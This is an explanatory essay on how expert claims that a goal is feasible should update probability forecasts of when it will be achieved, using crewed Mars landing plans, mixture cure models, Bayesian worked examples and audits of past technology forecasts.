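# How expert judgements of feasibility should update forecasts of timing

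## What it means to say a goal is achievable, and what it leaves open about dates

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to make or do, and when. Much of its evidence comes from domain experts, people who work in the relevant field. They can often make a feasibility claim with confidence, which states that people can reach a goal but gives no date. Anyone who has to plan around the goal wants a timing claim, which gives a date or a set of probabilities over dates. A forecaster who takes "it can be done" to mean "it will be done soon" will tend to expect things too early.

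"People can land on Mars" is a feasibility claim, and "People will land on Mars by 2040" is a timing claim about the same goal. If nobody pays for the trip until 2050, the feasibility claim may still be true, but the timing claim is false.

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group told President Nixon in *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) that NASA had the organisation and the technology "to land man on Mars within 15 years". The group thought a launch was achievable as early as 1981. Nobody has landed on Mars, and in August 2026 NASA still had no official date for a first crewed landing, according to Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026).

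The group attached conditions to its claim that people could land on Mars within 15 years. Someone would first have to study how flights of 500 to 600 days affect the human body, build very reliable life support and scout the planet with robots, and the timing of the main decisions would depend on the budget. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the group gave Nixon three options. The first required more than doubling the agency's budget by 1980 and put people on Mars in the 1980s, the second deferred the landing to about 1986, and the third deferred it indefinitely. Nixon chose none of them, and only the space shuttle survived from the group's list. So nobody tested the claim about 15 years, and the lack of a landing is poor evidence against it. But a reader in 1969 would have been wrong to infer from the claim that a landing by 1984 was highly probable. The same report showed that NASA's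 yearly spending had already fallen from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to 190,000.

Some statements that give a date are still only claims about feasibility. In 1962 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun wrote that a large Mars expedition "will be possible in fifteen or twenty years" (quoted by Day in *Forever Mars*). He was predicting when the means would be ready, but a landing also needs someone to use them. Early expert surveys also blurred feasibility and timing. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported a Delphi survey, in which the organisers question experts in rounds and show them the group's answers in between. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the survey asked for breakthroughs that the participants considered urgently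 needed and feasible within 50 years. A participant who listed a breakthrough might have meant that it would arrive in that time, or only that it could if somebody made the effort.

### Four strengths of feasibility claim

"Possible" covers claims of very different strength, and it helps to separate four of them:

1. No known law forbids it.
2. A known route exists: experts can name a sequence of steps to the goal, and they judge each step doable.
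3. A funded project could do it with present means.
4. A working demonstration exists.

Learning that no known law forbids a goal removes one reason to expect that it will never be achieved. It is almost no help with dates, because nobody can yet list the work required. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish problems that can be solved with hard work and resources from problems that need new ideas, and ask how anyone would predict a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers. In 2014 nothing known ruled out a proof or indicated when one would be found, so an honest forecast would have had to cover both the next decade and the next century.

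When the route to a goal is known, a forecaster can add up the steps. According to NASA's *Manned Mars Landing*, von Braun presented such a route to the Space Task Group on 4 August 1969, in a plan for a crewed Mars landing that a team had drawn up in 30 days. The steps that must be done in sequence set an earliest date. If all the steps are laborious but routine, the estimate of how long they will take may be fairly good, since Armstrong and colleagues think that project managers often estimate the length of projects well, provided they are not directly involved.

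The route leaves out any step that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will attempt it. Confidence in the whole route should also be lower than confidence in each step. Suppose that experts give each of five steps a 90% chance. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole route works as written with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a step fails, engineers may find another way to reach the goal, but that takes time. Europe's space agency published a route of this sort in 2003. According to Space Daily, it planned a technology mission in 2018, people on the Moon in 2024, an automated Mars demonstration in 2026 and a human landing around 2030 or 2033. Each stage relied on the one before it and on continued support from member states, and the agency did not keep to these dates.

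With a claim that a funded project could do the job with present means, the forecaster gets a duration. The clock starts when somebody pays. This is how to read the 15 years of 1969, and it explains how the three options could rest on the same engineering and yet put the landing in the early 1980s, in about 1986 or at no date at all. (The group may have overrated its claim. In 2026 NASA was still weighing how a crew should land and where the fuel for the return should come from, and no spacecraft has ever launched from the surface of Mars into orbit. A known route looks nearer the mark than present means.)

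The wait for a project's approval can be as long as the work itself. Early in 1969, NASA's managers wanted a space station for 12 people in orbit by 1975. President Reagan approved a station 15 years later, in 1984, and the first piece reached orbit 14 years after that. Work that has begun can also run late. When President Nixon ordered the shuttle in January 1972, NASA expected the first orbital flight in 1979, but it took place in 1981.

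A working demonstration shows that something is possible. If the goal was to do it once, there is nothing left to forecast. But often the goal is to do it again, or cheaply, or for millions of people, and most of the timing question remains open. Accordingly, the National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting lists the rate of diffusion, or how fast a technology spreads, separately from invention and timing.

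Showing that a goal is achievable may do little to settle when it will be achieved again. American crews landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. After the last landing, Nixon remarked that it might be the final time that century that people walked on the Moon, and Logsdon's *Lessons from the Past* (2018) argues that Nixon's own decisions between 1969 and 1972 ensured that it was. According to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026), NASA now aims to land people there again by the end of 2028, and its head, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged a range of challenges when he updated the plan in October. Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026) reports that the landers are still in development. If NASA keeps to its date, the gap between crewed landings will be 56 years.

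The Moon landings also show that a claim at one of the four strengths does not always imply the weaker ones. NASA stopped the assembly line for the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the crews, in 1968. A few years later the United States had demonstrated a Moon landing but no longer had the means for another.

### Putting probabilities on dates

The people who turn claims that a goal is achievable into probabilities are often outside forecasters, who do not work in the field themselves. They usually start from a base rate, meaning how often or how fast people reached similar goals in the past. This is one form of the "outside view", which Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe as gathering examples and claiming that they all follow one underlying trend.

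The difficulty is choosing the examples, and Armstrong and colleagues note that forecasters rarely justify their choice. For Mars, a forecaster could count official plans since 1969 for a crewed landing, none of which has succeeded. Or they could count large crewed space projects from the day of approval. Apollo took 8 years to its first landing, the shuttle 9 to its first orbital flight and the space station 14 to its first piece in orbit. Both are fair base rates, but only the first includes the wait for approval, so a forecaster who uses the second has to estimate separately when, if ever, approval will come.

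A good outside forecaster aims for calibration, which means that events given a 30% probability, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, says in a notice beside *Will there be a crewed mission to Mars before 2040?* that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Since a single event either happens or does not, a figure like this has to come from comparing many forecasts with many outcomes. It can only cover questions that have already closed, so it supports a forecast about the 2040s less well than one about next year. Calibration is also a limited measure of skill, since someone who knows only the right base rate and repeats it every time is well calibrated.

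For a goal with no fixed deadline, the natural form of forecast is a probability distribution over dates: 100 percentage points shared out among the periods in which the goal might be reached, with some of them set aside for "never". In September 2025 separate markets on Manifold put a successful crewed mission to Mars at 8% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 39% by 2040 and 69% within 30 years. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a rough distribution (rough because the wording varies a little from market to market):

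| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 17% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 14% |
| After 2040, within 30 years | 30% |
| Later than that, or never | 31% |

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects and combines predictions, gave a similar estimate. In October 2025, a panel beside the question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022) showed when 379 of them expected the first human landing. Their median date was January 2044, with a 25% chance of a landing before November 2036 and a 75% chance before May 2057.

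Both groups therefore gave "by 2040" less than an even chance. Such a forecast is consistent with near-certainty that people can land on Mars. Experts who think a landing is possible can still disagree just as widely about the date. Smithsonian magazine's *Occupy Mars* collected expert opinions shortly before the Curiosity rover reached the planet in 2012. Half of the experts predicted a human landing in the 2030s, and the other half were far less optimistic.

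Another Metaculus question, *When will the first manned spacecraft touch the surface of any planet* (2018), covers every planet, dwarf planet and moon except the Earth, the Moon and Mars. In the spring of 2025, 100 forecasters gave a median of March 2050 and put a 15.2% probability on no landing by 2100. That 15.2% includes both a landing after 2100 and no landing at all. Even if a goal is feasible, people may never choose to pursue it, or may lose the chance. The probability of eventual success can therefore be well below the probability that the goal is feasible.

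### Clarke's first law

The best-known rule about experts and possibility comes from "Hazards of Prophecy", a 1962 essay by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is "almost certainly right", and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Isaac Asimov later added the exception that when the lay public fervently supports an idea such scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

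Clarke offered an aphorism and no count of cases, but there is reason to expect experts to be more reliable when they call a goal possible than when they call it impossible. Only one route has to work for a goal to be possible, whereas an expert who rules it out has to have excluded every route, including those nobody has yet imagined. Experts have made some famous mistakes by calling things impossible.

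The law doesn't help with dates. A reader who applied it to von Braun in 1962 would have had reason to believe that a Mars expedition was possible, but no reason to believe his estimate of fifteen or twenty years, even if that was only an estimate of when the means would be ready. Thomas Paine, who ran NASA in 1969, separated feasibility from timing better than most enthusiasts. He told Agnew that people would certainly claim the planets and that the question was when, then suggested that it could be the early 1980s.

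### Plans as conditional claims

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave dates for its arrival, and sorted predictions into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions are claims about when people will reach a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios are claims about what will follow if certain conditions hold, such as mass unemployment if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a particular plan will achieve its goal if someone decides to carry it out. Their example is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The last type, issues and metastatements, covers problems with an approach, claims of impossibility and remarks about the field as a whole.

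A plan in this sense is a claim that something will work if someone does it. It leaves open whether anyone will do it, and when. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that someone funds a certain Mars plan early enough for a landing by 2040, and an 80% chance that the plan, once funded, works in time. The chance of a landing by 2040 through that plan is then 16%. An engineer who removes every remaining doubt about whether the plan would work can raise this only to 20%. The rest depends on funders, and the engineer may know no more about them than the forecaster does.

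When someone says a goal is achievable with a given effort, their estimate of the effort can be badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, as a plan. Its four organisers, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form concepts. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged the predictions very wrong and the tasks still unfinished. That judgement is a little harsh, because the organisers had promised only an advance, but the work certainly proved far larger than they supposed. Machines now use language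 fluently, some seventy years after that summer, so the claim about what was possible has held up for language at least, although the estimate of the effort was out by decades.

McCarthy and his colleagues knew as much about computing as anyone alive, and a forecaster in 1956 would have been right to take their confidence into account. It might have justified lowering the probability of "never", bringing forward the expected dates assuming success, or both. A bare conjecture should hardly have the same effect as a working machine, so forecasters also need to decide which part of a forecast each strength of claim should change.

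## How a feasibility judgement changes the probability of each date

A forecast of dates combines a judgement of whether people will ever reach the goal with a judgement of how long they will take if they do. A feasibility claim mainly affects the first judgement. Once a forecaster has written the two down separately, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how the claim should change the probability of any given date.

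Let p stand for the probability of eventual success. Let G(t), the waiting-time distribution, stand for the probability that people reach the goal within t years, given that they reach it at some time. Nobody can reach a goal within ten years without reaching it at some time, so the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities gives:

P(reached within t years) = p × G(t)

As t grows, G(t) climbs towards 1 and the product levels off at p. The remaining 1 − p is the probability of "never".

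Suppose a forecaster gives a goal a 60% chance of eventual success, and a 30% chance of success within ten years if it ever succeeds. Then p = 0.6 and G(10) = 0.3, so the chance of success within ten years is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Other dates can be estimated by assuming a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of success in the next year given no success so far. For a goal that people will eventually reach, the rate here is about 3.5% a year, which makes G(20) 51% and G(30) about 66%. A constant rate simplifies the arithmetic, but a real G(t) should be based on how long similar goals have taken.

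Medical statisticians worked out this split because treatment cures some cancer patients while others relapse. *Splitting it Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mixture cure model and writes it as F(t) = p · F₀(t), which is the formula above in different letters. The labels fit technology awkwardly, because a "cured" patient corresponds to a goal that nobody ever reaches and a relapse corresponds to reaching the goal. According to *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025), economists use the term "split-population models" and reliability engineers use "limited-failure populations".

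Forecasters of political events already separate feasibility from timing. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) modelled the conditions that put a country at risk of a coup or revolt separately from the triggers that decide when one happens. Sweden and Egypt may both go years without a coup, Sweden because the conditions for one are absent and Egypt because nothing has triggered one. A model that treats every country as at risk will overstate the danger in countries like Sweden and understate it in countries like Egypt.

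### The ceiling on a claim that changes only p

Suppose an expert now says that the goal is achievable. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that statement is if people will eventually reach the goal than if they never will. It depends on the expert and the circumstances. In this example it is 5, because experts would make the statement with probability 0.9 if people will eventually reach the goal and with probability 0.18 if they never will.

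Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out the odds form of the rule, in which the forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The old odds of eventual success are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives new odds of 7.5, so p rises from 0.6 to 7.5/8.5, or about 0.88.

Suppose also that experts are just as likely to make the claim when success is 5 years off as when it is 50 years off. The claim then carries no information about speed, so G(t) stays the same. The probability of success by each date rises by the same factor as p, which is 0.88/0.6, or about 1.47. The ten-year probability goes from 18% to 26%, and the thirty-year probability from 39% to 58%.

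For a likelihood ratio L, the factor is L / (1 + p(L − 1)). It grows with L but never exceeds 1/p, because the new p cannot exceed 1. In the example the ceiling is 1.67, so a claim of this kind cannot raise the ten-year probability above G(10), which is 30%, no matter how many experts agree or how eminent they are.

The same claim has very different effects on forecasters who start from different values of p. This is what a likelihood ratio of 5 does when G(10) is 0.3:

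| p before | p after | Factor for every date | Ceiling (1/p) | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 10 | 3% to 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 2.27 | 3.33 | 9% to 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 18% to 26% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 24% to 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 28.5% to 29.7% |

A forecaster who already has p at 0.95 should hardly change the forecast when an expert judges the goal feasible. If the two still disagree about the date, they disagree about G(t), and further assurances that the goal is possible won't resolve that disagreement.

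Strong evidence can therefore have a small effect on a probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, learning that a student has passed an exam multiplies the odds of one hypothesis about the student's earlier courses by 106, but multiplies its probability by only 1.42. That probability must have started at about 0.7, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, no evidence could have multiplied it by more than about 1.43.

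Metaculus forecasters gave a 15.2% chance that there would be no crewed landing by 2100 on any world beyond the Moon and Mars, so their p, the probability that one ever happens, was at least 0.848. Even proof that such a landing will happen one day could therefore raise their probability for any date up to 2100 by a factor of at most 1/0.848, or about 1.18. The chance of a landing by March 2050, their median date, would rise from 50% to at most 59%.

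For most feasibility claims even this ceiling is too high, because people may never do a thing that they could do. Suppose that the 40% our forecaster gives to "never" consists of 25% for goals that are infeasible and 15% for goals that are feasible but that nobody ever completes. Experts would judge the goal feasible with probability 0.9 in the second case, the same as if it were going to be achieved. The likelihood ratio between success and "never" then drops from 5 to 2, so p rises only to 0.75 and the ten-year probability only to 22.5%. Proof of feasibility would raise p to 0.8 and the ten-year probability to 24%. The ceiling on the factor is now 1 divided by the probability that the goal is feasible, here 1/0.75, or 1.33. This lower ceiling is more realistic for a crewed Mars landing, where money has been the obstacle at least as often as engineering.

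### Why the median date jumps

Many forecasters report a single date, usually the median, by which the chance of success reaches 50%. In the running example, the expert's claim shortens the median from about 50 years to about 23, because p × G(t) now reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 0.57 instead of 0.83. The ten-year probability rises by only 8 percentage points, and the forecaster has learned nothing about how fast the work will go. A reader who saw only the two medians would mistakenly think that the expert had brought the goal 27 years nearer.

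The median jumps because it lies where the forecast is nearly flat. With p at 0.6, the cumulative probability can never pass 60% and approaches that level slowly, reaching 46% after 40 years and 53% after 60. On such a flat curve, a small change in height moves the point where it crosses 50% by decades. The effect is especially large near p = 0.5. At p = 0.51 the median is 110 years away. Lowering p to 0.49 leaves the forecast with no median, but changes the ten-year probability by less than one percentage point.

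Early dates move less. The date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of success moves from about five years away to a little over three. The median wait given eventual success is 19 years both before and after the claim, because it depends only on G(t). If a forecaster publishes both p and this conditional median, readers can see which of the two has changed.

### Claims that are likelier when the goal is near

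So far we have assumed that an expert is equally likely to make the claim however far away the goal is. This is a fair assumption for the weakest sort of feasibility claim, that no known law forbids the goal, because that can be true centuries before the goal is reached. It is a poor assumption for stronger claims, such as that a funded project could succeed with present means. Experts are more likely to say this when success is close, because the parts and prototypes that bring the goal nearer also make them more confident.

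Bayes' rule handles this case too. Let T be the number of years until people reach the goal, with "never" as one of its possible values. Then:

P(T = t | claim) ∝ P(claim | T = t) × P(T = t)

The forecaster multiplies the old probability of each date by the chance that experts would make the claim if that date were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the simple case above, this chance is the same for every date and differs only for "never".

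Suppose that experts would make the claim with probability 0.9 if the goal is less than 10 years away, 0.7 if it is 10 to 30 years away, 0.5 if it is further off, and 0.18 if nobody will ever reach it:

| Goal reached | Before | Chance of the claim | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18.0% | 0.9 | 0.162 | 33% |
| In 10 to 30 years | 21.4% | 0.7 | 0.150 | 31% |
| Later | 20.6% | 0.5 | 0.103 | 21% |
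| Never | 40.0% | 0.18 | 0.072 | 15% |

The products add up to 0.487, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The ten-year probability is now 33%. A change in p alone could not have raised it above 30%, but G(10) has also risen, from 30% to 39%. The value of p rises less than before, to 0.85 instead of 0.88, because experts who are less likely to call distant goals feasible give weaker evidence of eventual success. The median falls to about 19 years.

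The total, 0.487, is also the overall probability that the forecaster would have given to hearing the claim. A period gains probability if the claim is more likely for that period than overall, and loses probability if the claim is less likely. "Later" hardly changes because the claim has a probability of 0.5 for that period, which is close to 0.487.

A favourable feasibility judgement can also slightly lower the probability of success in the near term. An expert who believed that a goal was two years off would probably say so, and one who says only that it "can be done" may not expect it soon. Suppose the expert would say only this with probability 0.5 if success is coming within ten years, 0.9 if it is coming later and 0.18 if it is never coming. Then p, the probability of eventual success, still rises to 0.87, but the probability of success within ten years falls from 18% to 17%.

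These results depend on numbers that few forecasters can measure. The ten-year probability is 26% if the claim is equally likely at every distance, and 33% if it becomes less likely with distance, as in the table. A forecaster would often be guessing which pattern applies, so it seems safer to calculate both probabilities than to rely on either alone.

### Years without success

Time passing without success is evidence as well. Each such year is more probable if the goal is out of reach than if it is within reach, so it lowers p. After t years the new value is:

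p(1 − G(t)) / (1 − p + p(1 − G(t)))

In the running example, a goal that people will eventually reach has a 49% chance of still being unreached after 20 years, while a goal they will never reach is certain to be unreached. If 20 years pass without success, p, the probability that people will ever reach the goal, therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.294/0.694, or 0.42. With a constant hazard rate, a goal that people will eventually reach still has a 30% chance of being reached in the next ten years, so the new ten-year probability is 0.42 × 0.3, or 13%, down from 18%. The forecast no longer has a median because p is now below 0.5.

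The near-term probability can sometimes rise even as the overall probability falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, and if it is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight. As the slots pass without a bus, the chance of one before midnight falls from 60% to 5/9 after five minutes, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. But the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5, because a bus that is coming must arrive by midnight and has fewer slots left. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that a goal will be achieved by a certain stage of a programme or not at all can properly lower p while raising the probability of success next year.

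People find these calculations hard. Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 61 students, and none produced a fully correct set of numbers. In about two-thirds of the answers, students held some probability constant. One student insisted that the chance of finding a letter in a desk stayed at its original 80% however many drawers turned out to be empty. An outside forecaster who years ago settled on p = 0.6 and has never revisited it is making the same mistake.

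How far p should fall depends on how soon the forecaster expected success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson calculated this for artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson started with a 20% probability that it was impossible, counted the years from 1956 to 2020 as failures, and tried several values for the chance of success in the first year. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, the probability that it was impossible rose only to 21%. At 1 in 100 it rose to 29%, and at 1 in 10 to 67%. A higher first-year chance could therefore lower the final forecast. The probability of success by 2036 was 7.9% for a first-year chance of 1 in 50, but 5.9% for 1 in 10. These figures ignore what researchers have learned from working on AI, so they aren't suitable as a forecast now, but the pattern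 holds for any goal.

A forecaster must also give "never" some probability at the start, because no run of failures can raise a probability of zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an old version of this problem. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a pattern that has held n times in a row will hold next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), but the probability that it holds for ever is zero. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave "for ever" a separate starting probability. If that probability is 1/2, it rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after the pattern has held n times.

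After 20 years without success, Haldane's version gives "never" a probability of 21/22, or 95%. The running example, restarted at p = 0.5, would give it only 67%. The difference comes from Laplace's assumption that every yearly chance of success is equally likely. Under that assumption, a reachable goal has a 50% chance of being achieved in the first year, so 20 failures in a row would be very unlikely. Few hard technical goals are that likely to be achieved in their first year, which is why Davidson rejected Laplace's rule.

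Failures are also weaker evidence when nobody was seriously trying. The decades without a Mars landing are better evidence about whether anyone will fund a mission than about whether a funded one would work, and p covers both. Davidson measured effort in researcher-years instead of calendar years, which doubled the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8% because the number of AI researchers was growing fast. Continued effort, however, is weaker evidence of feasibility than it may seem. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which leads to success. It shows that a researcher who has started does best to continue until the innovation turns up, and that with some probability it never does.

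If an expert says after the 20 years that the goal is still achievable, the same likelihood ratio of 5 raises p from 0.42 to 0.79 and the ten-year probability from 13% to 24%. The ten-year probability rises by a factor of 1.86, compared with 1.47 for the original claim, because failure has lowered p and so raised the ceiling on this factor to 2.36. A feasibility claim therefore matters more after a long period of failure.

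The order of the evidence does not affect the result. If the expert had spoken at the start, p would have risen to 0.88 and then fallen to the same 0.79 over the 20 years. In this example, about 45 years without success would cancel one such claim completely.

However, a forecaster may count the same claim twice. If the expert spoke at the start and merely repeats the statement 20 years later, a forecaster who multiplies the odds by 5 each time arrives at a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.79. The repetition deserves extra weight only to the extent that the expert could have changed position in between and would have done so if the work had gone badly.

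### Never, or only very late

Splitting a forecast into p and G(t) requires no assumptions, but estimating them does, because a goal that people will never reach looks the same today as one they will reach in 300 years.

Medical statisticians face this difficulty with far better data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that they can estimate the cured share only if the study lasts longer than the time by which every uncured patient would have relapsed. In their example from a leukaemia trial, the share of patients free of relapse and other failures is still falling after one year, but over seven years it flattens into a long plateau, which suggests a cured group. They also describe a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two lengths of follow-up, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed substantially from later ones, in unpredictable directions. A forecaster has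 one goal, no plateau to look at and no end of follow-up, so the value of p is always partly a judgement.

Replacing "never" with a very slow path has little effect on the probability of near dates. If the 40% on "never" moves to a path with a median wait of 500 years, the probability within ten years rises from 18% to 18.6%, and the forecast's median falls from 50 years to 44.

What the 40% stands for matters much more when a forecaster responds to an expert's claim that the goal is achievable. If it stands for a goal that is out of reach, the claim counts against it and the ten-year probability rises to 26%. If it stands for a slow path to an achievable goal, an expert would be just as likely to make the claim on the slow path as on the fast one, so the ten-year probability should stay at 18.6%. Forecasters therefore have to decide what the distant part of their forecast stands for before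 updating, and two whose forecasts for the coming decades are almost identical can be right to react quite differently to the same expert.

Some methods assume that success will come eventually. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) assume a constant hazard rate of unknown size. After T years without success, they put the chance of a further t years without it at 1/(1 + t/T). After 20 fruitless years, that means a 33% chance of success in the next 10 years and 83% in the next 100. After the same 20 years, the forecaster in the running example would give 13% for the next 10 years and no more than 42% for any period, however long. A feasibility claim that bears only on p cannot change the Sevilla and Erdil forecast, because p there is already 1. They warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Many of the goals for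 which people consult experts on feasibility are of this kind.

### When p and G(t) depend on the same unknown

The simple update also assumes that evidence can change p or G(t) without changing the other. Often both depend on the same unknown. If a goal is harder than it looks, for example, people are less likely ever to reach it and will take longer if they do.

Suppose the forecaster thinks the goal is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, p is 0.9 and G(10) is 0.36. If it is hard, p is 0.3 and G(10) is 0.12. Averaged over the two cases, p is 0.6 and the ten-year probability is 18%, as before. Suppose also that the expert is five times as likely to call the goal achievable if it is easy than if it is hard. When the expert calls it achievable, the probability that it is easy rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and p rises to 0.8. The simple method would then give a ten-year probability of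 24%, but the correct figure is 27.6%, because the expert's claim also makes a short wait more likely. If the forecaster became certain that the goal was easy, the figure would be 32.4%, which is again above the supposed ceiling of 30%.

Statisticians can partly address this by adding a frailty, a hidden factor that makes some cases slower than others. *A Weibull Mixture Cure Frailty Model for High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) describes how to add one to the cure model, but its frailty affects only the waiting time of the uncured. To represent what a forecaster means by difficulty, the hidden factor would also have to affect p. With two or three levels of difficulty, the forecaster can do this directly by writing out p and G(t) for each level and updating the weights on the levels.

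Years without success then lower the near-term forecast more. If the hazard rate is constant within each level, 20 years without success lower the probability of "easy" from 50% to 33%. They leave p at 0.43, about the same as in the simple method. But the ten-year probability drops to 11% instead of 13%, because the chance that success, if it comes, will come by the easier and faster path has fallen from 75% to 61%.

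## How often experts have been right about whether and about when

The running example used an assumed likelihood ratio of 5 for an expert's claim that a goal is achievable. To measure this ratio, a forecaster would need a record of such claims and how they turned out. The closest available substitute is a handful of audits in which researchers checked how many old technology forecasts had come true.

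In one of these audits, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If they are right, forecasters should rely on experts for p and on trend data for G(t). There is fair support for their conclusion about timing, but much less for their conclusion about experts.

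### Forecasts checked for the Pentagon

The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a record of past accuracy to compare with new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected published technology forecasts and kept those specific enough to check. They coded each forecast for nine attributes, including its method, its time horizon, the kind of technology and the type of publication. Then they searched for evidence of whether each predicted event had happened and in what year.

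The first round, which led to the 2013 article, covered 300 forecasts, according to Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). A second round in 2012 was much larger. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 good enough to assess and were able to verify 1,055, according to the online publication New Space Economy.

Fye and colleagues found that only two of the nine attributes had a statistically significant influence on accuracy: quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data. Forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. In the 2012 round, numerical trends again did better than opinion, and accuracy again fell as the forecast range grew. Six of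 the eight methods in that round did significantly better than a random guess.

In a 2018 follow-up, Mullins reused the statistical tests and the dictionary of forecasting terms from these rounds, and spelled out the scoring rules. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The analysts separately recorded whether the event had happened at all and how many years separated the predicted and actual dates.

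The analysts used the dictionary to turn loose wording into predictions they could grade. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "long term" meant 11 to 25. "Will", "should" and "likely" all counted as predictions that the event would occur. But the analysts excluded statements with "may", "could" or "is possible" because they did not consider these forecasts. This removed claims that something was merely feasible, so their figures for experts cover only predictions that an event would occur.

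### A second sample with the opposite result

The 2018 follow-up covered forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents, mostly of the 1960s to 1980s, and dealt with population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The analysts verified 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts, and Mullins then set aside 12 that had missed by more than 23 years. These are the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each:

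| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened within the window | Average miss when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Trends without numbers | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Numerical trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |

Experts ranked last at predicting whether the event would happen, which they were supposed to do best. The same firm, using much the same methods, got opposite rankings from two samples.

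The most likely reason is that the comparison reflects differences between the source documents rather than between experts and numerical trends. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND Corporation's 1964 Delphi survey, and some of its participants may have meant only that a breakthrough was feasible. The numerical forecasts came from three documents: a NASA study (68% success rate), a United Nations study of urban population (42.5%) and a United Nations study of agriculture (20%). The spread among these three rates is wider than the gap between experts and numerical trends.

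The methods were also used to forecast different kinds of events. If a growing population is going to pass some figure, the main question is when, whereas a breakthrough may never come. A method used mostly for population totals will therefore look good at predicting whether something will happen, even if the forecaster has no skill. The 2013 finding may have a similar weakness. Fye and colleagues reported that expert methods produced the highest number of forecasts that came true, but that number depends partly on how many forecasts each method contributed.

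The finding about timing held up better. Among events that happened, 73% of the forecasts from numerical trends fell within the window, compared with 53% of those from experts, and the experts missed by nearly twice as much on average. In both samples, then, trend data predicted dates better than experts did. The second sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of its expert forecasts come from that one survey.

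### Early, late and never

Mullins also confirmed that, among events that have happened, forecasts were too early as often as too late. The calculation leaves out events that have not happened, because they have no date from which to measure a timing error. Forecasters therefore cannot rely on this result to justify keeping experts' dates and only widening the range around them.

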